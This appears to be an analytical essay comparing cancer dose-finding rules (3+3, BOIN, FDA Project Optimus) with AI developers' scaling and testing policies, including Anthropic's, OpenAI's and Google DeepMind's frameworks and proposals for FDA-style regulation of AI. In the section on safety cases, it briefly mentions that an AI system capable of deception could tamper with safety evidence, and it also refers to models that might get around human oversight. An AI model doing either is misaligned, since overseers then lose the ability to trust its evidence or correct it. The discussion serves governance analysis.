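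Lonial, a myeloma specialist, says the extra stage slowed the trial, though the early measure of benefit may make up for the delay. He does not give results by dose. The three doses were much closer together than the two- to threefold spacing that Friends of Cancer Research and its FDA co-authors had recommended. Because 1 mg was the lowest dose compared, the randomized stage cannot show whether a smaller dose would have done as well, and any evidence against a smaller dose has to come from the earlier trials.

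Dosing came closer to blocking approval of belantamab mafodotin, GSK's antibody drug for multiple myeloma, which often damages the surface of the eye and blurs vision. GSK applied to sell it in two drug combinations. Both had delayed progression in phase III trials, but FDA reviewers doubted that the company had found the right dose. In July 2025, the agency's advisers voted on whether the benefits outweighed the risks at the proposed dosage. The votes were 5 to 3 against the combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone, and 7 to 1 against the one with pomalidomide and dexamethasone. That October the FDA approved GSK's proposed starting dose, but only in the bortezomib combination and only for patients who had had at least two earlier treatments, a much smaller market than GSK had applied for.

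## How trial protocols changed after 2021, and what sponsors object to

The FDA pressed the makers of iberdomide and belantamab mafodotin about the dose when the drugs were already in late-stage development. Phase I trial protocols show whether companies now plan differently from the start.

### What one research network found

The Sarah Cannon Research Institute's network runs many phase I cancer trials each year. Deepak Bhamidipati, Vivek Subbiah and colleagues at the institute reviewed the network's protocols from 2021 to 2024 and published the results in *JCO Oncology Advances*. According to Targeted Oncology's *A Review of Early-Phase Trial Design in the Era of Project Optimus* (2025), they recorded how each trial raised the dose and whether it then tested two or three doses in larger groups. They also recorded whether each trial assigned patients to those doses at random, asked patients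 about side effects and required biopsies.

Subbiah's summary in OncoDaily, *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials*, covers 367 trials. The share with a Bayesian design, such as the CRM or BOIN, rose from 48% to 75%, and 30% of the trials had a dose-optimization plan. Riviere and colleagues report that 40% of the protocols used the 3+3 rule and 32% used BOIN. Use of the 3+3 rule was falling and use of BOIN was rising.

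These figures are roughly consistent. If the Bayesian share averaged about 60% over the four years, BOIN accounted for a little over half of it, and other designs such as the CRM and mTPI for the rest. Together with the 3+3 rule's 40%, that covers almost all the trials, so either the network ran very few that used accelerated titration or other fixed rules, or the percentages use slightly different totals.

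The rise in Bayesian designs is weak evidence of dose optimization, because a company could switch to BOIN and still take the MTD straight into phase III. Dose-optimization plans are the better measure of what Project Optimus changed, but the published statements about them seem to conflict.

### Thirty percent or "the vast majority"

In Targeted Oncology's *FDA's Project Optimus Drives Increased Dose Optimization in Early Trials* (2025), Bhamidipati says that fewer than 20% of protocols mentioned dose optimization in 2021, and that "the vast majority" included a plan in 2024. Subbiah's 30% looks much too low to fit the 2024 claim, unless it is the share across all four years.

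Some arithmetic can test that reading. Thirty percent of the 367 protocols, or about 110, had a plan. Suppose the protocols were spread evenly over the four years, about 92 a year, and 15% of those from 2021 had a plan.

| Share with a plan in 2024 | Share this leaves for 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 22% |
| 80% | 12% |

The first row shows a plausible rise. The second is hard to believe, because it would mean that plans became rarer after 2021 and then suddenly common. A figure of 80% would still be possible if the review included fewer protocols from 2024. With 50 from that year, the other years would average 22%.

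So the two statements can both be true, but "the vast majority" is probably an overstatement. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development*, a review of drug safety policy, more cautiously describes a rise from under 20% to a majority. The two researchers may also have counted different things, since a protocol can mention testing a second dose without committing the company to a randomized comparison.

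A planned dose comparison may also never happen, because many phase I drugs are abandoned before that stage and a company can amend its protocol. Bhamidipati points to the growing use of backfill cohorts, another change that takes effect sooner.

### Why published trials look so different

*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* reports that 74% of trials published from 2020 to 2022 used the 3+3 rule, which is far from the Sarah Cannon figures. Riviere and colleagues also cite a review of published protocols whose figure is between the two.

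| Trials counted | Years | 3+3 rule | Model-based, model-assisted or Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | 2020–2022 | 74% | 11% |
| Published protocols | 2017–2023 | not given | 19% |
| Sarah Cannon protocols | 2021–2024 | 40% | 48%, rising to 75% |

Part of the gap exists because results are published several years after the protocol is written. Most of the Sarah Cannon trials would not have published results by the end of 2022.

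Sponsor type explains less than one might expect. Riviere and colleagues describe the Sarah Cannon protocols as industry-sponsored, while companies paid for only 55% of the trials in the published count. But companies in that count used the newer designs about as often as universities did, so removing the university trials would barely change the 74%.

Which companies took part probably matters more. The published protocols and the Sarah Cannon ones cover three of the same years, yet only 19% of the published ones used a newer design. University teams publish their protocols in journals more often than companies do, so the published set may lean towards academic trials. Sarah Cannon's may lean towards companies that can afford a large commercial network and have their own statisticians. The rate across the field is probably between the two.

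If the network is typical of industry, reviews of company trials published from about 2025 to 2028 should find that fewer than half used the 3+3 rule.

### How much the FDA can take credit for

Nearly half of the network's protocols already had a Bayesian design in 2021, the year the FDA began Project Optimus. Companies had chosen most of those designs too early to have been reacting to the project. AstraZeneca, for example, had switched to model-based designs years earlier.

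The later rise also has several possible causes. The FDA declared BOIN fit for purpose in December 2021, and Riviere and colleagues note that its use then grew, but that nobody can separate the effect of that decision from other influences, such as easy-to-use software. Doctors' views had shifted too. Lonial, for example, defends the choice of 1 mg of iberdomide by arguing that drugs acting through the immune system need not be pushed to the point of toxicity. Even Brian Heiss, an FDA reviewer who works with Project Optimus, told Precision Oncology News that the project was "a response to the changing oncology drug development landscape".

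The FDA's claim is stronger for the dose-optimization plans. Few protocols had them in 2021, the agency asked for them, and companies had shown little interest in paying for them before approval. The timing fits the draft guidance of January 2023 better than the final version. The review of drug safety policy credits the final guidance, but companies had already written most of the protocols in question when it appeared in August 2024.

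The size of the FDA's effect remains a guess without a comparison group. Trials of drugs that companies did not intend to sell in the United States would provide a rough comparison. Riviere and colleagues call for a systematic review of protocols and published trials to find out whether practice has changed since 2021.

### What statisticians had ready

Their own review covers the 722 papers on dose-finding methods that statisticians published between 1990 and September 2025. Statisticians had already developed much of what the FDA wanted. Designs that weigh benefit as well as toxicity began to appear around 2005, and 199 of the 491 papers proposing a new design propose one of this kind.

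Those designs mostly follow one of two rules. Efficacy-driven designs look for the dose with the most benefit among those that are safe enough. Utility designs score every possible outcome and look for the dose with the highest average score. The two rules can select different doses, as the earlier example of a drug whose benefit levels off shows. Suppose doctors give 100 points for tumour shrinkage without a DLT, 60 for shrinkage with one, 40 for neither, and 0 for a DLT without shrinkage. Suppose also that toxicity and benefit occur independently.

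| Dose | Patients with a DLT | Tumour shrinks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50 |
| 2 | 12% | 38% | 58 |
| 3 | 25% | 40% | 54 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 48 |

A utility design with these scores targets dose 2. An efficacy-driven design that rules out doses with a DLT rate above 30% targets dose 3, which produces two more responses per hundred patients. The FDA's definition of an optimized dosage allows either, depending on how much a company values those two responses.

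Few statistical designs addressed other parts of the guidance. The FDA wants drug levels in the blood measured in every trial, but only 23 of the 491 designs use them to choose a dose. Only four use patients' own reports of side effects. The review drew 96% of its papers from statistical journals, so it may have missed work on patients' reports in medical journals. Still, companies had no established method for following some of the advice.

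Methods for randomizing patients among doses were more common. Riviere and colleagues count 97, though elsewhere in the review they give 86. Of the 97, 49 randomize after escalation has ended, 39 during it, and nine do both. Waiting until escalation ends fits the usual sequence of trials, but by then the best dose may have been ruled out on an early estimate from a few patients. Randomizing during escalation avoids that, but it needs prompt results on tumour shrinkage, and those can take months.

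### Cost and delay

Sponsors' most basic complaint is that these changes take money and time. Applied Clinical Trials (2024) reports that a phase I trial designed with Project Optimus in mind is typically slightly longer, more expensive and harder to run, because it needs more patients and data. But it argues that the work would otherwise come later, and that doing it early may spare a company from revisiting the dose.

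That answer holds only for drugs that get far enough to need the later work. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *Interpreting Data from Dose-Finding Studies in Early Phase Oncology Trials* (2023), 9% of phase I drugs reach registration. If a randomized comparison took 80 extra patients at $100,000 each, it would cost $8 million. Running one for every drug would then cost the industry about $89 million per registered drug. If companies waited for early signs of benefit, and a third of the drugs that showed them reached registration, the figure would fall to $24 million.

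The cost objection is strong against comparing doses for every drug, but much weaker against comparing them once a drug looks promising. The FDA's advice allows the second approach. Sponsors can look for early signs of benefit in backfill cohorts, then run the randomized comparison.

The objection about delay is harder to answer. A trial that enrols eight patients a month takes ten months to enrol 80, and about four more to see whether the last patient's tumour shrinks. If a drug adds three months of life for 10,000 patients a year, patients lose about 2,500 years of life when it arrives a year late. Few experimental drugs do that much good, but delay does the most harm with those that do. An extra year's wait for a drug that resembles several already on sale harms patients very little.

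Companies can recover some of the time by comparing doses within the main trial, as in the iberdomide study, because patients on the chosen dose also count towards the final result.

The FDA's leaders have been trying to cut delays in other ways. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) called early-phase trials "a bottleneck" and announced two trials that send key results to the agency as they come in. AstraZeneca is running one in lymphoma, and Amgen, the maker of sotorasib, is running the other in small-cell lung cancer. The agency hopes to shorten or remove the gap that usually follows each phase while a company analyses its data. That could make up for some of the time a dose comparison takes, but it would not make patients enrol faster or side effects appear sooner.

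### Comparisons too small to decide

Companies can also object that they may pay for a comparison and still not know which dose is better. Small trials are imprecise, as the earlier example with 40 patients per dose showed, and often one dose appears more effective while the other is better tolerated. In that example, tumours shrank in 45% of patients on 200 mg and 40% on 100 mg, but 45% of patients on 200 mg had to reduce their dose, compared with 20% on 100 mg.

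One proposal is to combine such results into a single number. In pharmaphorum's *Dose optimisation in oncology* (2026), Pascal Piedbois, who works for One2Treat, a vendor in this field, recommends a measure called net treatment benefit. Doctors and patients rank the outcomes by importance, and the method then compares every patient on one dose with every patient on the other. A dose wins a pair if its patient did better on the most important outcome that differs between the two. Net treatment benefit is the share of pairs that one dose wins minus the share that it loses.

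Suppose we compare pairs of patients, one on each dose, first on tumour shrinkage and then on dose reductions, and that the two outcomes are unrelated. On shrinkage alone, the patient on 200 mg does better in 27% of pairs, the patient on 100 mg does better in 22%, and 51% are tied. Comparing dose reductions then breaks about half of the ties, mostly in favour of 100 mg. Overall, 100 mg wins 40% of pairs and loses 33%, a net benefit of about 8 percentage points. If dose reductions are compared first, the net benefit of 100 mg rises to 22 points.

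The calculation makes the trade-off explicit, which helps a company defend its choice, but it can't make estimates from 80 patients more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −16 to +32, and the interval for the 22-point difference also just includes zero.

The better reply is that a company has to choose a dose anyway, and without the comparison it would have only the escalation results, which are even more limited. A small trial can at least show that one dose is much harder to tolerate, as the sotorasib trial did.

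### The burden on small companies

Applied Clinical Trials predicts that smaller biotechnology firms will find the guidance hardest to follow. A firm with two years of funding and only one drug, which it cannot yet sell, cannot easily spend 14 months comparing doses.

A small firm may also have to explain a lower response rate to its investors. Suppose 100 mg and 200 mg of a drug both shrink tumours in 40% of patients, and the company tests each dose in 40 people. By chance alone, the lower dose will show fewer responses in about 45% of such trials. A company that then picks 100 mg because patients tolerate it better has made the right choice, but it announces a lower response rate than it would have with 200 mg. Investors who look mainly at that rate may conclude that the drug is weaker.

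Applied Clinical Trials suggests that a firm planning to sell its drug after phase I may get a better price if it has already optimized the dose. That depends on the buyer. A large company that expects questions from the FDA has reason to pay for this work, which it would otherwise have to do itself. A buyer that looks mainly at the response rate would pay more for data on the higher dose.

Large companies have been more welcoming, at least in public. Shaily Arora, a regulatory executive at AstraZeneca, said at a conference in July 2025 that initiatives such as Project Optimus were "fundamentally grounded" in better care for patients, according to Clinical Trials Arena (2025). But regulatory executives work with the FDA, so they are unlikely to criticize it publicly.

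### Unclear expectations

At the AACR's annual meeting in April 2026, Mirat Shah reviewed the project's first five years for the FDA. According to Piedbois in pharmaphorum, she said that companies had changed their development strategies but still interpreted the agency's expectations differently. Speakers at the session said randomized phase II trials were increasingly the preferred way to choose a dose.

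There is also confusion about whether the advice is binding. The review of drug safety policy says that Project Optimus "mandates" early randomized studies. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, a paper on the FDA's 2026 draft guidance, correctly describes the 2024 guidance as nonbinding. Even if a company's lawyers know this, its managers may well treat the guidance as mandatory, because the FDA can still put a trial on hold.

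Companies can also analyse the same comparison in different ways. Suppose that 5 of the 18 patients who responded in the 200 mg group did so only after cutting their dose, as did 1 of the 16 in the 100 mg group. If every response is credited to the patient's starting dose, the higher dose leads by 45% to 40%. If only responses before a dose cut count, it trails by 32.5% to 37.5%. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* points to recent work that would have companies state in advance exactly which effect a trial is meant to estimate and how the analysis handles patients who reduce or stop the drug.

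The FDA has tried to explain its approach, including through a 2024 workshop with the AACR that led to three articles on choosing doses at successive stages of development, starting with the range to test in the first human trial. Friends of Cancer Research had earlier proposed a "dosing snapshot", a document in which a company would set out its main dosing considerations for the agency. Riviere and colleagues also want the FDA to say which statistical methods suit which purpose. They want a study of how FDA reviewers have judged companies' dose plans and what happened when companies departed from the guidance.

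Not all companies want firmer rules, though. A working group from the consortium of large firms whose 2022 survey found little unfamiliarity with newer designs has since argued for deciding case by case when to optimize a dose and how much evidence to collect. The decision would depend on the disease, how the drug works and how far apart its helpful and harmful doses are. A fixed requirement, such as 40 patients on each of two doses, would end the uncertainty, but it would be too much for some drugs and too little for others. The more the FDA adapts its advice to each drug, the more companies depend on meetings with its reviewers, and the agency has had fewer reviewers since 2025.

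## The rules AI developers use to decide when to test before scaling further

AI developers have faced the same choice between a fixed requirement and case-by-case judgement. They make each new model more capable largely by training it with more computation, and they can't predict which dangerous abilities the extra computation will bring. A scaling rule is a developer's promise about how much a model may grow before the developer stops to test it again, which results will delay the next step, and who judges those results.

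Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its rule in September 2023. It credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and described itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

### What effective compute measures

All three companies measured growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company doubles its computation and finds a training method that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Without the adjustment, a company could train a far more capable model with the same amount of computation and not trigger a test.

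Effective compute is hard to measure. Anthropic (2023) planned to infer it from how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A new model that predicts as well as the old method would have with four times the computation has four times the effective compute. A year later the company planned to use a weighted mix of data from areas such as coding and science, and warned that it might replace the measure. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* combined model size, the amount of data, algorithmic progress and computation. The same model could therefore count as a fourfold rise under one company's measure and a threefold rise under another's.

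The measure also leaves out much of what happens after the main training, when developers can make a model more capable by fine-tuning it (training it further on narrower material), giving it tools or writing better prompts. Anthropic and Google therefore added a second rule, to test every three months.

### The first three rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the smallest step of the three.

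| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in effective compute that triggers a test | 4 times | More than 2 times | 6 times, as an aim |
| Other triggers | Every 3 months | A major algorithmic breakthrough, or any other sign of a non-trivial change in ability | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| What holds up further development | A model passes the warning tests before the next level's safeguards are ready | Safeguards cannot bring a "critical" risk down to "high" | A model passes the warning tests before safeguards are ready |
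| Who decides | Company managers, with board approval for any change to the policy | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | Not stated |

Suppose a company has tested a model trained with one unit of effective compute, and now spends 100 days training one with 20 units, at a steady pace. Under OpenAI's rule, it would test at 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, on days 10, 20, 40 and 80. Under Anthropic's, it would test at 4 and 16 units, on days 20 and 80. Under Google's, it would test at 6 units, on day 30, and the next test would not come until 36 units. Under Google's rule, the model's effective compute would therefore more than triple after the last compute-triggered test.

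Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its best model, Claude 2, at level 2, meaning the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet likely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half the tasks on a list related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

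If a model triggered the warning tests for level 3 before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate. If the tests proved too strict, it could write new ones, but it had to revise the policy with the board's approval before resuming training. If the model had already gone past the level, the company would lock down the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

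OpenAI scored each model from "low" to "critical" on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on persuasion, and on the ability to act on its own. The company could release a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. A forecast alone could stop work. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, staff discover a better way of prompting and predict that a model still in training will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months, so the company halts the run until it has safeguards. OpenAI described pausing as a last resort, and its chief executive could decide without hearing from the safety advisory group.

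Google's rules were more flexible. If a model passed the warning tests too early, the company would pause development or take other steps, such as writing more precise tests.

### Why two, four or six

OpenAI gave no reason for choosing a twofold step. Anthropic explained why it needed a step and a margin, but not why it chose a fourfold step.

Anthropic argued that a model can cross a dangerous threshold while tests are still running, so it aimed to set its warning tests to trigger when a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the threshold. In the worst case, a model just misses the trigger at one test, and its effective compute grows fourfold by the next. It is then only a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below the threshold. If that second test comes on day 60 of a run at a steady pace, the model reaches the threshold on day 90, so staff have about 30 days to finish testing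 and stop the run.

Google set both the step between tests and the safety margin at a sixfold increase in effective compute. In the worst case, the step uses up the whole margin, and the next test comes just as the model reaches the dangerous level. Google noted that a sixfold increase corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, which helps engineers picture the step but does not justify its size.

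To place a warning test six times below a threshold, a company has to know how much of a dangerous ability a model shows at that point, and nobody knew this. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the margin should be.

*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued for smaller steps. In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold rise in computation. A change that affected the risk could therefore emerge over a threefold rise, between two of Anthropic's tests. The assessment favored OpenAI's rule, provided the company could stick to it. One example of a skill that is not dangerous in itself is weak evidence of how fast dangerous skills emerge, but the companies offered no evidence on that either. Anthropic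 accepted part of the point in 2023, when it suggested that higher levels might need a test at every doubling of computation.

### Late tests and changed tests

In a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic reported "a small number of instances" in which it had not met the full letter of its policy. During the policy's first year, it completed some evaluations three days late.

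Being three days late on a three-month schedule is trivial for safety, but an outsider could not have discovered the delay, because only the company knew when each test was due.

A change to the tests mattered more. The 2023 policy defined level 3 partly by a list of autonomy tasks. Anthropic later replaced those tasks with others it considered a stronger check, without first revising the policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's explanation that the tasks were placeholders and the old wording was ambiguous about whether a revision was necessary. The new tasks may well have been better, but a company that can replace its tests can also unintentionally move the point at which it has to stop.

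### How Anthropic gave up the fourfold step

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold step but made it part of a preliminary check. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), staff first determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested fully, meaning it had a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. If it was, they carried out the full assessment, ideally within about a month.

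The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment at any time. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit the next scale-up to less than fourfold.

Anthropic had moved the calendar trigger from three months to six because the shorter interval pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. It also stopped naming its tests in advance. Staff now had to make the case that the model was far enough from each threshold, and if they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. This made the 2024 policy stricter than the first in how it treated uncertainty. The chief executive and the officer judged the case.

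Anthropic stopped requiring tests at set amounts of growth when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the models it has released and some that it uses internally. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

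Whether reports at fixed intervals are looser than a fourfold step depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute rises ninefold. If two years of such progress happened in one, effective compute would rise 81-fold.

| Annual rise in effective compute | Rise in 3 months | Rise in 6 months | Time to rise fourfold |
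|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 1.7 times | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| 81 times | 3 times | 9 times | 3.8 months |

At the slower pace, even reporting every six months is more frequent than the old step would have required. At the faster pace, effective compute could rise ninefold between reports, more than twice the old limit. The separate analyses might fill the gap, but they depend on the company's own judgment of what counts as significantly more capable.

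### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite mainly to its difficulty applying thresholds. Models had come close to some, and the company often could not tell whether they had crossed them. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

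Anthropic also doubted it could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Governments had also moved slowly on safety. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

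In 2023 Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. Under its 2026 policy, it firmly promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It added in April that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

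These reasons explain why Anthropic stopped tying automatic consequences to its thresholds, but they explain much less well why it dropped the fourfold step. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold can still estimate whether effective compute has risen fourfold and schedule a test. Anthropic did have doubts about effective compute as a measure, which in 2024 it had called a fairly new concept. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who supported the rewrite described it mainly as learning from design flaws and welcomed the end of old requirements that had distorted safety work.

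The new thresholds have been no easier to define. Anthropic revised the definition of its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. One part of the definition depends on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress the company would expect without it. Nobody can observe what the rate would have been without AI, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

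The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other developers already create.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and cut the four risk levels to two, "high" and "critical". The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* explains the argument for the cut, which is that every new model was already at least "medium" and the company could release "medium" models anyway. The commentary still regrets the change, because the lower levels had helped people compare how dangerous different models were.

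Under OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice under the oversight of a board committee. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

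Google revised its framework in February 2025, September 2025 and 2026. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, a two-sentence summary of the February text, describes tests of how close a model is to a critical capability level. It mentions no compute step, but a summary that short could easily omit one. In the 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google warns that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

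OpenAI began with twofold steps and Google with sixfold steps, but either company may no longer follow them. The shift towards judgement is clearer. All three companies now tie at least some of their safeguards to what their rivals do, which none of them did in the first versions of their rules.

### Asking for an argument instead of a number

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, so a developer would have to explain why a model is safe enough to build as well as to release.

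If a developer needs a convincing safety case to continue training, unclear results stop the run, whereas under a rule that only schedules tests, training continues unless a test shows danger. Anthropic's 2024 policy already worked partly this way. Under the company's 2026 recommendations for the industry, developers would make a strong argument for safety instead of following a list of controls.

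The weakness is that someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide. It also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind these arguments, and that a system capable of deception could tamper with the evidence.

To make a safety case for continuing a training run, the developer would also have to predict what the model could do after more training. In 2024, Anthropic could offer only informal forecasts of that kind. The prediction would become less reliable the further the model grew, so a sensible safety case would have to state how much growth it covers. The developer would need a new one after that, so scaling would again happen in steps of some size.

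### Who can enforce the rules

For most of their history, only the companies themselves could enforce these rules. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether it made good decisions. Staff can report breaches anonymously. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require an outside review, which the company may keep private.

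The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is a fixed amount of raw computation, so it doesn't account for better algorithms. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about such models, test them, require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

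The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It provides for lighter tests at trigger points during a model's development, but each company chooses its own trigger points, based on time, training computation or some other measure. A company could therefore test at every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in computation, or use trigger points that don't depend on computation.

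US states have mostly required transparency from AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not set how often developers must test during training, so the state can enforce only the testing they have committed to. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish their safety plans.

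That gives a company a reason to promise less. An investigator could use training records to check whether a company had tested at each fourfold rise, but it would be much harder to prove that the company should have considered a model "significantly more capable".

Companies have also begun to separate their legal duties from their own rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the California act and the EU code. The framework's processes apply to released models, and to internal models only when they might get around human oversight. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for its main decisions about risk, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Laws that apply mainly to released models give regulators little control over whether a training run should stop halfway.

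The accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives the US government no power to halt a training run.

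## What the 3+3 case suggests for AI scaling rules, and where the comparison fails

The FDA can stop a cancer trial before the first patient takes the drug. No American agency has the same power over an AI training run, and people who want such an agency often use the FDA as their model. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped lead to today's AI, called for an FDA-style approval system, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

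Researchers who have studied the FDA closely are more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. They say this works for drugs because the regulator can tell what the product is and who makes it, knows which harms to look for, can see that the tests take place, and would probably notice a company developing a drug in secret. They think frontier AI may not meet these conditions yet, though it could later.

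The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) grew out of a discussion among experts. Asked whether AI needs an FDA, many answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute thinks FDA methods suit finished applications better than the general-purpose models underneath them, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to the idea and recommends seriously considering approval rules for frontier models.

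These writers mostly compare how governments approve drugs with how they might approve AI models. The lessons below instead compare the 3+3 rule with AI scaling steps, so they are inferences from the history of cancer trials, not findings from this literature. Published work on AI supports some of the reasoning.

### Rules that outsiders can check

Trials kept using the 3+3 rule over better designs partly because a nurse could check it. The CRM stayed at about 6% of published trials, while BOIN, which does its modelling in advance and puts the results in a table, became more common. If AI is similar, a sophisticated way of judging risk will spread only when somebody turns it into a form that an outside examiner can apply.

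Developers have moved the other way, from fixed growth steps towards their own judgement of when a model is significantly more capable. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), companies' published thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. AI's closest equivalent to the CRM may be the approach in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). It uses Bayesian networks, which link uncertain events by their probabilities and which few examiners could check by hand.

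A developer could put such a model's results in a table, as BOIN does. The table below is an example with invented numbers. Its last two columns use the two rates of progress from the previous section.

| Share of warning tests the model passes | Growth in effective compute allowed before the next full test | Time this takes at 9 times a year | At 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
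| Some, but under half | 2 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Half or more | None until safeguards are ready | – | – |

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives some support for starting this simply. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older ways of overseeing people and companies and found that almost all began as one rule at one point. One example is the stock exchange rule that halts trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide in a panic. They want AI companies to answer questions about control with a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested.

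A table for AI scaling would rest on weaker evidence than BOIN's. BOIN's table follows from a target DLT rate, and doctors can count DLTs. Nobody knows how much harm to expect from a model that passes half its warning tests, so a table would make a guess look like a measurement. The guess might also be hard to change once it became policy. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks entrenching policies that don't work, and waiting leaves society exposed. As an example of an arbitrary number, the AI Now Institute cites a 2023 US executive order that required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold was just above the largest model then in use, so it covered no existing system.

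This is a good argument against a table that decides whether a model is dangerous, but a weaker one against a table that only sets when tests happen and what the company publishes afterwards. An examiner can check a date or a fourfold rise without knowing how dangerous the model is. The evidence from oncology is also confounded, because BOIN had free software and the FDA's endorsement as well.

### What the rule aims at

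Statisticians spent three decades showing that the CRM found the MTD more often than the 3+3 rule, but for many targeted drugs the MTD was the wrong dose to look for. Arguments about whether to test AI models at every twofold, fourfold or sixfold rise in effective compute could have the same problem, because a developer can test very often and still measure the wrong thing.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI thresholds mostly use a model's abilities as a proxy for risk. The UK nuclear industry limits the risk itself. It treats a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 for each year a plant operates as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Many AI developers look instead at marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline. The baseline is often other AI models, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that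 this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

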